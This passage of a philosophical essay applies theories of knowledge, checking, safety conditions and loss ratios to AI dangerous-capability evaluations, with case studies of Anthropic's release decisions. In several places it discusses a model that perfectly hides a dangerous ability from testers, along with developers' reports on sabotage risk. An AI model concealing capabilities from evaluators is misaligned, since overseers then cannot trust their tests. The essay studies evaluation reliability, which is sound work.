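An evaluator might likewise know that a capability is absent without having checked. Anthropic's conclusion about its small model Haiku 5.5 may be an example. It relied largely on the fact that more capable models fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but those models might well have fallen short even if Haiku 5.5 had somehow had the capability. Anthropic may still know that Haiku 5.5 lacks it, just as Ernie knows about the bag, but insofar as its conclusion depends on other models, it has not checked.

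Melchior's proposal also makes the problem with closure less serious. It sounds absurd to say that you know a model cannot do something but do not know that it is not hiding the ability. It sounds much less absurd to say that you have checked that it cannot do it, but have not checked that it is not hiding the ability perfectly. The philosopher Peter Baumann has defended a limited form of closure for checking. *Replies to the Critics of Knowing and Checking* (Melchior 2023) describes his proposal roughly as follows: someone who has checked one claim and deduces a second from it has also checked the second, unless checking the first required taking the second for granted. Melchior rejects closure for checking but notes that the two views agree about the zebra. Baumann's exception would be useful in an evaluation report, because an evaluator could say what she had checked and add that she had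 assumed the model was not concealing anything.

Baumann also doubts that this is what people ordinarily mean by checking. He imagines a chemist who sees a substance catch fire, looks at a chart and tells a colleague that it is phosphorus. When asked how he knows, the chemist says he has just checked. Baumann thinks he has, although the chart would have given the same answer if this substance had been an exception. Melchior replies that if only phosphorus can catch fire in those conditions, the chart would not have misled the chemist, but if other substances sometimes do, we would no longer say he had really checked. Melchior admits that people use "check" loosely, especially once they know a method gave the right answer. But before the result is in, it would be odd to say that someone could check by a method that always gives the same answer.

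If knowing does not require checking, something else must explain why people so often deny knowledge when a test would have missed an error. Melchior argues that when people ask whether a claim is true and consider how to settle it, they tend to think nobody can know it by a method that would have given the same answer even if the claim were false. At other times they do not have this tendency. So a reader might accept that a developer knows its model is harmless, then change her mind when someone asks how the developer ruled out concealment. Melchior does not officially say which reaction is correct, but has some sympathy with the view that people can know in both situations.

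Siscoe asks why checking should have this effect. One possibility is that checking is a kind of inquiry, and people usually inquire only into what they do not know. It sounds strange to say, "I know that it is raining, but I will check whether it is raining." But it sounds fine to say, "I know I locked the car, but I am double-checking to be certain," so people can sensibly check what they already know. Melchior doubts the inquiry explanation because, although knowing something is a reason not to inquire into it, inquiring does not stop anyone from knowing. He suggests instead that people correctly notice a method is no good for checking and then assume, rightly or wrongly, that it is no good for knowing either. Another critic, Marian David, asks whether anyone could test these psychological claims. Melchior agrees that they should be tested and that the explanation is incomplete until then.

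Melchior also discusses a case that his explanation does not cover. A diner knows that only 1% of pizzas contain soy oil, and hers contains none. If little depends on it, people are inclined to say she knows that her pizza has none. If she is allergic to soy, they say she would have to ask the chef, even though she never raised the question herself. Becker suggests extending the explanation to people who ought to check, as well as those who are considering it. This seems sensible for evaluators, who may have a duty to check for a dangerous capability even if they already know it is absent.

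Evaluators sometimes need to check their tests as well as their models. Suppose an evaluator runs the same test on fifty models, gets fifty null results, accepts every one as correct, and concludes that the test is very reliable. She would have reached the same conclusion if the test could not detect anything. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping, and Melchior argues that it can never count as checking. Checking a source requires a second source that does not fail in the same circumstances. A second benchmark built from the same templates would therefore be of little use. A positive control could show that the test detects the capability in at least one model that has it.

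Of the objections, Danilo Šuster's comes closest to the evaluator's situation. In his example, a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has an extremely rare disease looks only at the statistics and concludes that the patient does not have it. The statistics would have been the same if the patient had been ill, so on Melchior's account the doctor has not checked. Šuster thinks that a doctor who combined the statistics with observations of the patient would have checked to some degree, though perhaps not well enough for the patient's family. Melchior replies that such a doctor has checked a different claim, about how likely the patient is to have the disease.

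The evaluator had most of her confidence before she sent a prompt, so that part is like the confidence of the doctor who looks only at the statistics. But she also examined the model, and if it had the capability, she had about a 41% chance of seeing it. That is a poor check, but sending 5,000 prompts would have made it a good one. Šuster therefore seems right that, for a test like hers, checking comes in degrees.

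## The view that knowledge requires only that one could not easily have been wrong

The evaluator may still know that the capability is absent even though her test is a poor check. Ernie seems to know that his rubbish is in the basement, because the chute is so reliable that he could not easily have been wrong. Some philosophers think knowledge requires this safety condition instead of the sensitivity condition. On this view, whether the evaluator knows depends mainly on how easily the model could have had the capability.

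### Three versions of the condition

Ernest Sosa, Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson are the best-known defenders of the condition, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares their versions. All three consider near possible worlds in which the person forms her belief in the same way she actually did. Worlds in which she forms no belief do not count against her, so it doesn't matter if the evaluator could easily have not run the test. The versions differ in how much error they allow and which false beliefs count.

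Sosa's 1999 version requires that if the person believed the claim, it would be true. On the standard theory of such conditionals, every true belief would meet this requirement, because the actual world is the nearest world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Sosa means something stronger, roughly that the claim is true in all the near worlds in which the person believes it, so being wrong in even one of them rules out knowledge.

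Pritchard is more lenient, requiring the belief to be true in all the very near worlds but only in most of the other near ones. This follows from his account of luck. If a sniper's bullet misses you by a centimetre, you are luckier than if it misses you by a metre, because less would have had to be different for it to hit you. Similarly, a possible mistake threatens knowledge more the nearer it is.

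Like Sosa, Williamson allows no error in any near world, but in some of his formulations, error also includes false beliefs in similar claims that the person forms on a similar basis.

Sosa's version differs from Pritchard's and Williamson's when a claim could not have been false. Suppose someone who can't do the sums tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin picks the first, which is true in every possible world, so the belief meets Sosa's version. It fails the other two because the coin could easily have led to a false belief about the other sum. Similarly, if an evaluator identifies a model by its exact weights, her true belief that this network never produces a certain text could not have been false, so it meets Sosa's version even if she has not tested the network. Whether it meets the other two also depends on what her method would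 have led her to believe about other networks she could easily have been testing.

### How it differs from the sensitivity condition

The sensitivity and safety conditions are not equivalent, though they sound alike. The sensitivity condition says that if the model had the capability, the evaluator would not believe it was absent. The safety condition says that if she believed it was absent, it would be absent. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", but this does not hold for statements about what would have happened. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a party that Olga attended and Boris did not. It may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away, because he might have gone if he had known she wouldn't be there.

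To apply the sensitivity condition, the evaluator considers the nearest world in which the model has the capability, however far away that world is, whereas the safety condition requires her to consider only near worlds. If the model lacks the capability in all of those, her test cannot miss it in any of them. Similarly, your belief that you are not a brain in a vat can meet the safety condition, as long as you are not one in any near world.

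A belief can also meet the sensitivity condition but fail the safety condition. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to show her correct temperature, 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief meets the sensitivity condition. But in another near world, she reads the thermometer and gets the wrong answer.

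### What its defenders gain

The safety condition allows Ernie to know where his rubbish is, at least on the lenient reading. It also allows us to know that sixty golfers will not all get a hole-in-one, since we would be wrong only if the swings, spins and gusts of wind turned out just right sixty times.

Its defenders also say that it respects closure. Suppose an evaluator knows that her model cannot do a dangerous task. Then there is no near world in which the model perfectly hides the ability, because she would believe falsely in that world that it couldn't do the task, and her belief would fail the safety condition. She can therefore infer that the model is not perfectly hiding the ability, and that belief meets the condition too. Unlike Nozick, defenders of the condition do not have to say that she knows the model can't do the task but doesn't know whether it is hiding the ability. However,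 the condition does not give her evidence against concealment. If there is a near world in which the model perfectly hides the ability, she doesn't know that it can't do the task or that it isn't hiding the ability.

Combining many claims is more difficult. Pritchard's version allows each of a hundred beliefs to be false in a few near worlds. If those worlds are different for each belief, the claim that all hundred are true could be false in many near worlds. Williamson argues for allowing no near errors by comparing knowledge with safety from ordinary danger. If you are safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, then you are safe from being shot. This would not follow if "safe" meant only that the risk was small, because small risks add up.

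In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) accepts a surprising consequence of his approach, that people can know objectively improbable truths in extreme cases. Suppose an evaluator clears 100 models, each of which independently had a 1% chance of having a dangerous capability. The chance that all 100 lacked it was only 37%. Yet if she knows of each model that it lacks the capability, she can come to know, by careful reasoning, that all 100 lack it. But someone deciding whether to release the models would also want to know that there was a 63% chance that at least one was dangerous.

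### The same test with different starting points

In the running example, the evaluator would miss the capability about 59% of the time. Under the safety condition, this matters only if some near version of the model has the capability. Suppose the company would have needed different data, far more computing power and a new training method to give the model the capability. The evaluator's belief is then true in every near world, and she would meet the condition even if her test missed the capability 99% of the time. Suppose instead that the company almost trained the model on a collection of virology papers, which would have given it the capability. In some near world, the company used the papers, the 520 answers were still harmless, and she wrongly believed that the capability was absent. She then does not know that the capability is absent, although she ran the same test and got the same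 results.

Even a worthless test can meet the condition. If a model could not easily have been dangerous, a tester whose software logs every answer as harmless meets Sosa's version. She may not meet Williamson's broader version if she could easily have been testing a dangerous model that day, because she would have cleared that one too. *Etiological Proper Function and the Safety Condition* describes several theories that also require knowledge to come from a person's ability to get things right. A broken logger gives the tester no such ability. The 520 prompts give the evaluator some, since she would have had a 41% chance of seeing a dangerous answer if the model had the capability, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

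The starting point also affects how probable the capability is after a clean test. The evaluator began at 1% and ended at about 0.6%. Suppose she had begun at 50%. Of 10,000 such models, 5,000 would have the capability, and about 2,970 of those would give 520 harmless answers, as would all 5,000 of the others. The capability would therefore be present in about 37% of the models with clean results. In general, if the starting probability is π and the miss rate is m, the probability after a clean test is

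πm / (πm + 1 − π)

| Starting probability | After 520 clean prompts | After 5,000 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.007% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 37% | 0.7% |

Someone who starts at 50% would need about 5,100 clean prompts to reach the 0.6% that the evaluator reached with 520. The evaluator's low figure comes mostly from the starting point. If the two people run the same test, the sensitivity condition gives the same result for both, because it depends only on what the test would have shown if the model had the capability. The safety condition can give different results, but only if the facts behind their starting points make a capable model a closer possibility in one case than in the other.

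### Why an unlikely error can still be near

A capable model can be very near even when the starting probability is 1%. Suppose the company had 100 equally suitable data sets, one of which would have produced the capability, and picked one at random. The chance of picking the dangerous one was 1%, but a capable model is very near because only the random number would have had to be different. Someone else might start at 50% just because she knows little about the model, but a capable model is far away if the company could not have produced the capability without years of further work. Even then, if she still gave a 37% chance that the capability was present, she would not know that it was absent.

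Omar's lottery ticket causes a similar problem. It would have won if a few balls had dropped differently, so there is a near world in which he wrongly believes that it lost. If the safety condition allows no near errors, he does not know that it lost, which is what most people would say. But the philosopher John Greco points out that Ernie's bag could also have snagged in a few near worlds, so Ernie would not know where his bag is either. If the condition requires truth only in most near worlds, Ernie knows where his bag is, but Omar also knows that his ticket lost. *How to Play the Lottery Safely?* (Zhao, 2020) examines several attempts to escape this dilemma.

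Pritchard answers that a losing ticket could easily have won, because only a few balls had to fall differently, while a bag will not snag in a good chute unless many more things change. Zhao replies with the case of Lottie, who has a ticket with the number 13 and believes from the odds that she will lose. A few hours later, a chemical reaction makes ball 13 swell too much to fit through the machine's outlet. For Lottie to win, someone would now have to open the machine, notice the ball and fix it. On Pritchard's version, everyone with a 13 could then come to know that they will lose, while players with other numbers could not. Yet all the players are relying on the same odds, and none of them has heard about the ball.

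The evaluator would be in Lottie's position if, without her knowing, the dangerous data set had become unusable just before the company made its random choice. The model could then much less easily have been capable, but it would be odd to say that this let her know the capability was absent.

Sosa has come to favour the weaker version and thinks people in Omar's position do know that they lost. According to Sosa, we deny this because we confuse the safety condition with the sensitivity condition. Zhao objects that Sosa offers no psychological evidence for this, and that if Sosa were right, we would also deny that Ernie knows, since his belief fails the sensitivity condition too. Williamson thinks Omar cannot know from the odds alone that he lost, but allows that someone might know it in another way, perhaps by deducing it from the knowledge that he won't be able to afford a house this year.

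Zhao proposes that knowledge requires that the belief be true in most near worlds and that the person not believe an error is near. Omar thinks he could easily have won, whereas Ernie has no reason to think that the bag could easily have snagged. The proposal explains our judgements about both cases well, but it creates a problem for evaluators, whose job includes thinking of ways they could be wrong. An evaluator who never wondered about the training data might know that a capability was absent, while a more careful colleague who wrongly thought that the company had nearly used virology papers would not. Zhao could reply that misleading information often takes away knowledge, and that it does so here too.

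Some philosophers doubt that the problem can be solved this way. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that the problem threatens every current version of the view that requires a belief to stay true in nearby possible worlds. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues that nearness explains what people know no better than probability does.

Pritchard has also proposed that the risk of an event depends on how near it is rather than how probable it is. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2019) starts from this view. On its own, nearness seems a poor guide to whether to release a model. If a company picks a data set at random from a collection in which one is dangerous, disaster is about equally near whether the collection has 100 data sets or a million, but the company should prefer to pick from the million.

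### Costume parties and clocks about to stop

Other objections rely on cases in which someone seems to know something despite having nearly been wrong. *Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus 2012) discusses one by Juan Comesaña. A guest asks a woman for directions to a Halloween party, and she correctly says that it is down the road on the left. The host has told her that if Michael asks, she should give him the same directions and then phone so that the party can move to another house. The guest nearly came disguised as Michael. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is, even though he could easily have believed the same thing on the same basis and been wrong. In a case by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, the woman next to a man drinking pure water would have added a tasteless toxin to it if she hadn't just won the lottery, but he still knows that the water is pure.

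Bogardus replies that in both cases the danger had passed before the person formed the belief. Someone who puts on a gas mask just before the room fills with gas was in danger, but can now breathe safely. Similarly, once the guest had decided against the disguise, he was no longer in danger of being misled. *Safety*, a chapter of *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, agrees that the error could not easily have happened once he had decided. If he had decided by tossing a coin, however, it could easily have landed the other way, so the chapter concludes that he would not know where the party was.

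An evaluator usually tests a model after much of its training is over. If the company considered training on virology papers in March but decided against it, Bogardus's argument suggests that a world in which the model is capable is no longer near in June. On the chapter's account, this may depend on whether the company made a firm decision or left the choice to chance. But defenders of the condition can't hold fixed everything that happened before the test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if near worlds had to share our whole history up to the moment when someone formed a belief, some true beliefs about the past and present would meet the condition trivially, including the evaluator's belief about a finished model. She therefore has to consider how the model's training could have gone differently, but it is unclear how far back she should look.

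Bogardus gives a further case in which the danger has not passed. Smith looks at an extremely accurate clock, which shows 8:22, and correctly believes that it is 8:22. Someone has left a radioactive isotope near the clock. The isotope could decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22, but it has not decayed yet. Smith could easily have arrived a couple of minutes later and read the wrong time from a frozen clock. Bogardus thinks Smith knows the time anyway, because the clock is working perfectly when she looks at it.

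The same could happen with a test. Suppose an excellent detector correctly clears a model that could easily have been dangerous, just before a software fault causes the detector to clear every model it tests. The evaluator could easily have been wrong, but she seems to know that the model is harmless, because the detector was working when she used it.

A defender could reply that reading a working clock and reading a frozen one are different methods. Williamson distinguishes methods this finely, holding that drinking pure water and drinking water with an undetectable toxin provide different bases for believing that the water is pure. But it is hard to say how fine the distinctions should be. If "reading a clock that shows the right time" counts as a method, even someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment has used a method that never fails.

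Someone can also meet the condition but seem to be right by luck. Jones believes that a dry match will light when he strikes it. It does, but only because of a freak burst of radiation. In every near world, friction would have lit it, so his belief is true in all of them. In *Safety and epistemic luck*, Hiller and Neta (2007) argue more generally that the condition fails to capture the idea that knowledge excludes luck. They consider a similar alternative and conclude that it doesn't work either.

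### Being right and being able to tell

In *Beware of Safety*, Piller asks why anyone who cares about the truth should want to meet the safety condition. A man wakes on his wedding day and sees from his watch that it is ten to nine. He is due to marry at nine. He badly wants to know the time, but he does not want his belief to be true, and he certainly doesn't want it to be true in near worlds as well. He wants to believe that it is ten to nine if it is, and to believe something else if it isn't. Piller concludes that people who want the truth want their beliefs to fit the world. The safety condition instead concerns whether the world would fit a particular belief.

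Piller distinguishes wanting to know the time from wanting a particular belief about the time to be knowledge. The man can want to know the time without wanting his belief that it is ten to nine to be knowledge, since that would require it to be ten to nine, which he doesn't want. Similarly, a developer hopes that its model is harmless, but the evaluator's job is to find out whether it is.

According to Piller, people are safe from error when they can tell the relevant things apart. He gives the example of a brother who notices an insult only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever the brother believes he has been insulted, he is right and could not easily have been wrong. But he misses all subtler insults, so he is hardly safe from error. An evaluator who reported a capability only when a model produced a complete, working weapon design would have the same problem. Her positive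 reports would be reliable, but she would clear many dangerous models.

This is a good reason for evaluators to want more than the safety condition requires. They need tests that respond differently to dangerous and harmless models. But Piller does not ask people to guard against every remote possibility. On one of his accounts, it is enough to get the right answer in all near worlds, whatever that answer is. If no near version of the model has the capability, the evaluator can do this even with a weak test. Piller prefers an account based on what someone can tell apart in normal conditions. The evaluator does badly on that account, because she would usually fail to recognise a capable model. Piller admits, however, that this account would violate closure if taken as a theory of knowledge.

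### Who decides which worlds are near

All versions of the safety condition depend on which worlds are near, and critics say that its defenders settle this by first deciding who knows what. Williamson largely accepts this criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we may have to decide whether someone has knowledge before we can tell whether she meets the condition. He does not intend the condition as a definition of knowledge.

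This makes Williamson's version very hard to refute. If you think that Smith knows the time, you can conclude that the worlds with a frozen clock are not similar enough to count. Bogardus leaves Williamson's version out of his argument for this reason. But it also means that an evaluator can't use Williamson's version to find out whether she knows that a capability is absent. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology*, the philosopher John Hawthorne recognises that if we say almost nothing about nearness, the condition may describe the structure of knowledge without being very informative about particular cases.

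Bogardus gives a reason to be careful about measuring how near two worlds are by how much they differ. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. A world where he pressed the button and the wire failed would have been much more like ours, but we don't think that would have happened. Bogardus therefore recommends starting from judgements about what would have happened, and only then drawing conclusions about which worlds are near. Following this advice, an evaluator would ask what would have happened if the company had made a different choice that it could easily have made.

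*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) applies the condition to beliefs based on the outputs of machine-learning models. One example is a program that detects Covid from chest X-rays but relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. Its training images with and without Covid came from different collections, and the spacing happened to differ between them. Even when the program is right, it could easily have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient standing slightly differently, so a doctor who trusts it may not know that the patient has Covid. Similarly, suppose an evaluator marks a model's answers with a program that treats polite answers as harmless. If the model could easily have given dangerous answers politely, the evaluator could easily have been wrong.

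Vandenburgh warns against measuring nearness by how similar the data are. Moving a patient a few centimetres may change most of the pixels in an X-ray, although the world has hardly changed. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the program receives the same pixels, but much more about the world would have to be different.

Vandenburgh instead proposes that a possibility is near if its probability, given the program's output, is above some threshold. Suppose a program mistakes SARS for Covid. This rarely matters in a hospital with hardly any SARS patients, but if there are many, even a correct diagnosis of Covid fails the condition, because the patient could easily have had SARS.

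This would give evaluators something they could estimate, but it would make the safety condition much more like an ordinary requirement of high probability. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, Omar's one-in-a-million chance of winning would be too remote to count, so the condition would no longer explain why he does not know that he lost. The quality of the evaluator's test would also matter again. If her 1% starting probability is right, the chance that the model has the capability is still above the threshold after 520 clean prompts, at 0.6%, but falls below it after 5,000, at 0.007%.

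## The view that evaluators should act on odds and stakes instead of claiming knowledge

Whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is small enough to ignore depends on what happens if the evaluator is wrong. It might be acceptable if the model could at worst help someone deface a website, but not if it could help someone start a pandemic. On one view, evaluators should therefore estimate how likely the model is to have the capability and how bad each possible mistake would be, and base the decision on both, instead of asking whether they know the capability is absent.

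### The loss ratio

A developer deciding whether to release a model can make two mistakes: releasing a dangerous model or needlessly delaying a harmless one. Write *R* for the cost of releasing a dangerous model, *D* for the cost of a needless delay, and *P* for the probability, given the test results, that the model has the capability. Releasing then has an expected cost of P × R, and delaying has an expected cost of (1 − P) × D. Releasing is the better choice, or at least no worse, if

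P × R ≤ (1 − P) × D

Dividing both sides by (1 − P) × R gives

P / (1 − P) ≤ D / R = 1 / L

The left side is the odds that the capability is present, and the loss ratio L is R divided by D. So the developer should release the model only if these odds are at most 1/L. Kaur gives this rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and uses it to work out how strong a clean result has to be.

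In the running example, the evaluator's odds that the model had the capability were 1 to 99 before the test and about 1 to 167 after 520 clean prompts. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the company should release the model. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, the company should wait, even on the same evidence. The table shows how many clean prompts would be enough to justify release, assuming as before that a capable model would show the capability on 1 prompt in 1,000.

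| Starting probability | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 2,312 |
| 30% | 3,756 | 6,058 |
| 50% | 4,603 | 6,905 |

At L = 100, the evaluator needed only 11 of her 520 prompts, because her starting odds almost met the standard. A company that reported the 520 prompts but not the starting odds would make the test look much more important than it was.

The rule does not require her to know anything about the capability. At L = 100, the company should release the model even though, on Nozick's account, she does not know that the capability is absent. At L = 1,000, the company should wait even if, unknown to her, the model could not easily have had the capability and her belief meets the safety condition.

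Developers usually have other options, such as releasing a model with extra safeguards. Suppose that L is 1,000, a needless delay counts as a loss of 1, and safeguards add a loss of 0.2 but prevent 90% of the harm. After 520 clean prompts, the expected loss is about 6 for an unprotected release, 1 for a delay and 0.8 for a release with safeguards. The company should then release the model with safeguards, even though the capability is probably absent.

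### Whether stakes affect knowledge

The rule treats the evidence and the stakes separately. Some philosophers think the stakes also help determine what someone knows, a view called pragmatic encroachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two cases from Jason Stanley. In the first, a couple drive past a bank on a Friday and see long queues. One of them was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago, and she says she knows it will be open tomorrow. In the second, they have a bill to pay and almost no money in their account, so they must deposit their pay by Saturday. When her partner points out that banks sometimes change their hours, she concedes that she doesn't know. Her evidence about the bank is the same in both cases. Stanley concludes that the more important a question is, the harder it is to know the answer.

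Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar view from the link between knowledge and action. If people can know something despite a small chance of error, and whatever they know is a good enough basis for action, then a change in the stakes alone can change whether someone knows it. The same small chance of error may be acceptable when little is at stake but not when a great deal is.

Two evaluators could run the same test on the same model and get the same results, one for a company that will give the model to ten vetted laboratories and the other for a company that will publish the model's weights. On this view, the first evaluator might know that the capability is absent while the second does not.

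The main objection is that people should not gain or lose knowledge just because the stakes change. Michael Blome-Tillmann points out that the view lets us say someone knew something until the question became important. An evaluator could know on Monday that a model is harmless and no longer know it on Tuesday, when her company decides to publish the weights, even though she has learned nothing new about the model. Stanley has suggested ways to accept such results. Other critics think traditional accounts of knowledge can explain the bank cases. Perhaps the woman with the bill still knows the bank will be open, but saying so would be misleading when she ought to check.

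Contextualists, including Keith DeRose, think that what "know" means depends on the conversation. A man can count as tall in a conversation about jockeys but not in one about basketball players, though his height is the same. Similarly, the same evidence can be strong enough to count as knowledge in one conversation but not in another. A colleague at lunch might truly say that both evaluators know the capability is absent, while an official at a hearing about pandemics might truly say that neither does. But nobody could truly say in a single conversation that one knows and the other doesn't, unless the standard changed partway through.

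Critics object that contextualism implies ordinary speakers are surprisingly ignorant of how their own word "know" works. If the colleague and the official met, they would think they disagreed, but contextualism implies that both were right. People readily notice that "tall" depends on the comparison, but they don't notice the similar dependence that contextualism attributes to "know". Others, including John Hawthorne, argue that contextualism conflicts with plausible principles about knowledge.

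Both views create a problem for an evaluator who writes "we know that the capability is absent". If pragmatic encroachment is right, a reader with more at stake may not be able to know this from the same evidence. If contextualism is right, the reader may apply a stricter standard than the evaluator had in mind. Publishing the odds avoids both problems, because readers can compare the odds with their own loss ratios.

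### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. A model would need stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy also required these protections if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold, so the burden of proof was on the claim that the capability was absent.

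The most direct test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The average score was 25% without a model, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The improvement was 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4.

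Both models were below the lower limit of 2.8, but Anthropic thought Opus 4 was too close to it to rule the capability out. This was sensible for such a small trial. Opus 4 would have exceeded the limit if the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, while Sonnet 4 would have exceeded it only if that group had averaged below 15%. Anthropic reported the average as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If 13 points was the spread among participants, the average for nine people is uncertain by about 4 points, so chance could easily explain a difference of 3 points but less easily one of 10.

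The other evidence was mixed. Red-teamers thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, but that Sonnet 4 did not improve on earlier models enough to matter. Both models still made critical errors. On 33 questions about biological weapons, each did better than experts on 17, fewer than the 27 that would have worried Anthropic.

Two long virology tasks make the judgement about Sonnet 4 look less secure. Anthropic intended a score below 50% to rule the capability out and a score above 80% to show that it was present. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the range where Anthropic's own criteria called for further evaluation. The company had also used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4 in the trial with people. It planned more tests but did not expect them to change its conclusion. Anthropic based its decision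 that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter protections on its judgement of the evidence as a whole, since some tests had not ruled the capability out.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' biological tests for the research group Epoch AI. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons. The tests largely left out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, and developers had published little about many of the tests. Ho and Berg also questioned the 5-times threshold, because nobody could have reached five times a baseline of 25% if scores could not go above 100%.

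They nevertheless thought that Anthropic was largely justified in protecting Opus 4, because the tests made the risk plausible. This combination fits the loss-ratio rule, but it makes little sense if a developer has to know that a model is dangerous before acting. The choice was between releasing Opus 4 with and without the stricter protections, and needless protections do much less harm than a needless delay. The loss ratio was therefore higher, so a lower probability was enough to justify acting.

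Anthropic had another reason to act early. After its previous model, it had decided to protect its next frontier model even without establishing that this was necessary. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company says it wanted to be ready before protection was required and to start improving the safeguards through use. These benefits made a false alarm even less harmful. But the same reasoning might have justified protecting Sonnet 4 as well, unless that model was much less likely to have the capability or protecting it had greater drawbacks. Anthropic explained the difference in terms of test results and thresholds, and did not compare the odds and drawbacks for the two models.

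### What developers now say about ruling out a capability

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic 2026). It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

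Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer specifies in detail, in advance, which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. For misaligned models, this argument can at first depend heavily on what the models are unable to do. As the risk becomes "harder to rule out", developers should add evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the models' propensities. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, which brings the policy closer to the view that evaluators should act on odds and stakes.

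Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also makes graded claims. It says that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. In November the company went further and made a decision based on what it expected from models it had not yet built. It said in a filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

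OpenAI also used the language of ruling out for Astra, whereas Google DeepMind's framework is more categorical and treats the risk as acceptable below its listed levels. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The loss-ratio rule requires both estimates, although the Code also allows them to be given in words rather than numbers.

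### Who pays for caution

Safeguards can have drawbacks even when they work. Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 4 to block some legitimate requests, so it let some vetted organisations apply for exemptions. Running the filters also took extra computing power. A false alarm hurts biologists whose harmless questions are blocked, and also patients if safeguards slow down medical research.

The loss from delaying a model is harder to estimate because it depends on what competitors do. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. If so, the loss from a needless delay includes more than sales, and the loss ratio is lower than it seems. But this argument is convenient for a company that wants to release a model. The policy requires approval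 from Anthropic's board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Competition does not always prevent a pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

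A developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore use too low a loss ratio. As Ho and Berg point out, it would also have a reason to test too little. This is a good argument for letting a regulator or another independent body set the loss ratio before anyone sees the results. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

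### Giving a plain answer

Regulators and the public often want to know whether a model is dangerous, and "the odds are 1 to 167" may not seem like an answer. A law that requires stronger security for dangerous models also needs a clear threshold.

A developer can say what it will do without claiming to know what the model can do. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 when it applied the stricter protections and said it had not determined whether they were necessary. But it also said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4 at the time. Anthropic had defined a higher capability threshold to test against, for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, but readers could not tell which protections it had decided were unnecessary.

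Words such as "unlikely" are easier to read than odds but may not be precise enough for a decision. One reader might take "unlikely" to mean 1 in 5 and another 1 in 50. If releasing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the first reader would delay the model and the second would release it.

Kaur recommends that developers publish the loss ratio and starting odds with each clean result, so that readers can substitute their own. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one result that gave even the basic counts, the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials.

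### When people disagree about the starting odds

The most common objection to the rule is that nobody knows the right starting odds. The evaluator began at 1% and her colleague at 30%, and neither can prove the other wrong. People can also disagree about the loss ratio, and someone who wants a particular decision can choose numbers that produce it.

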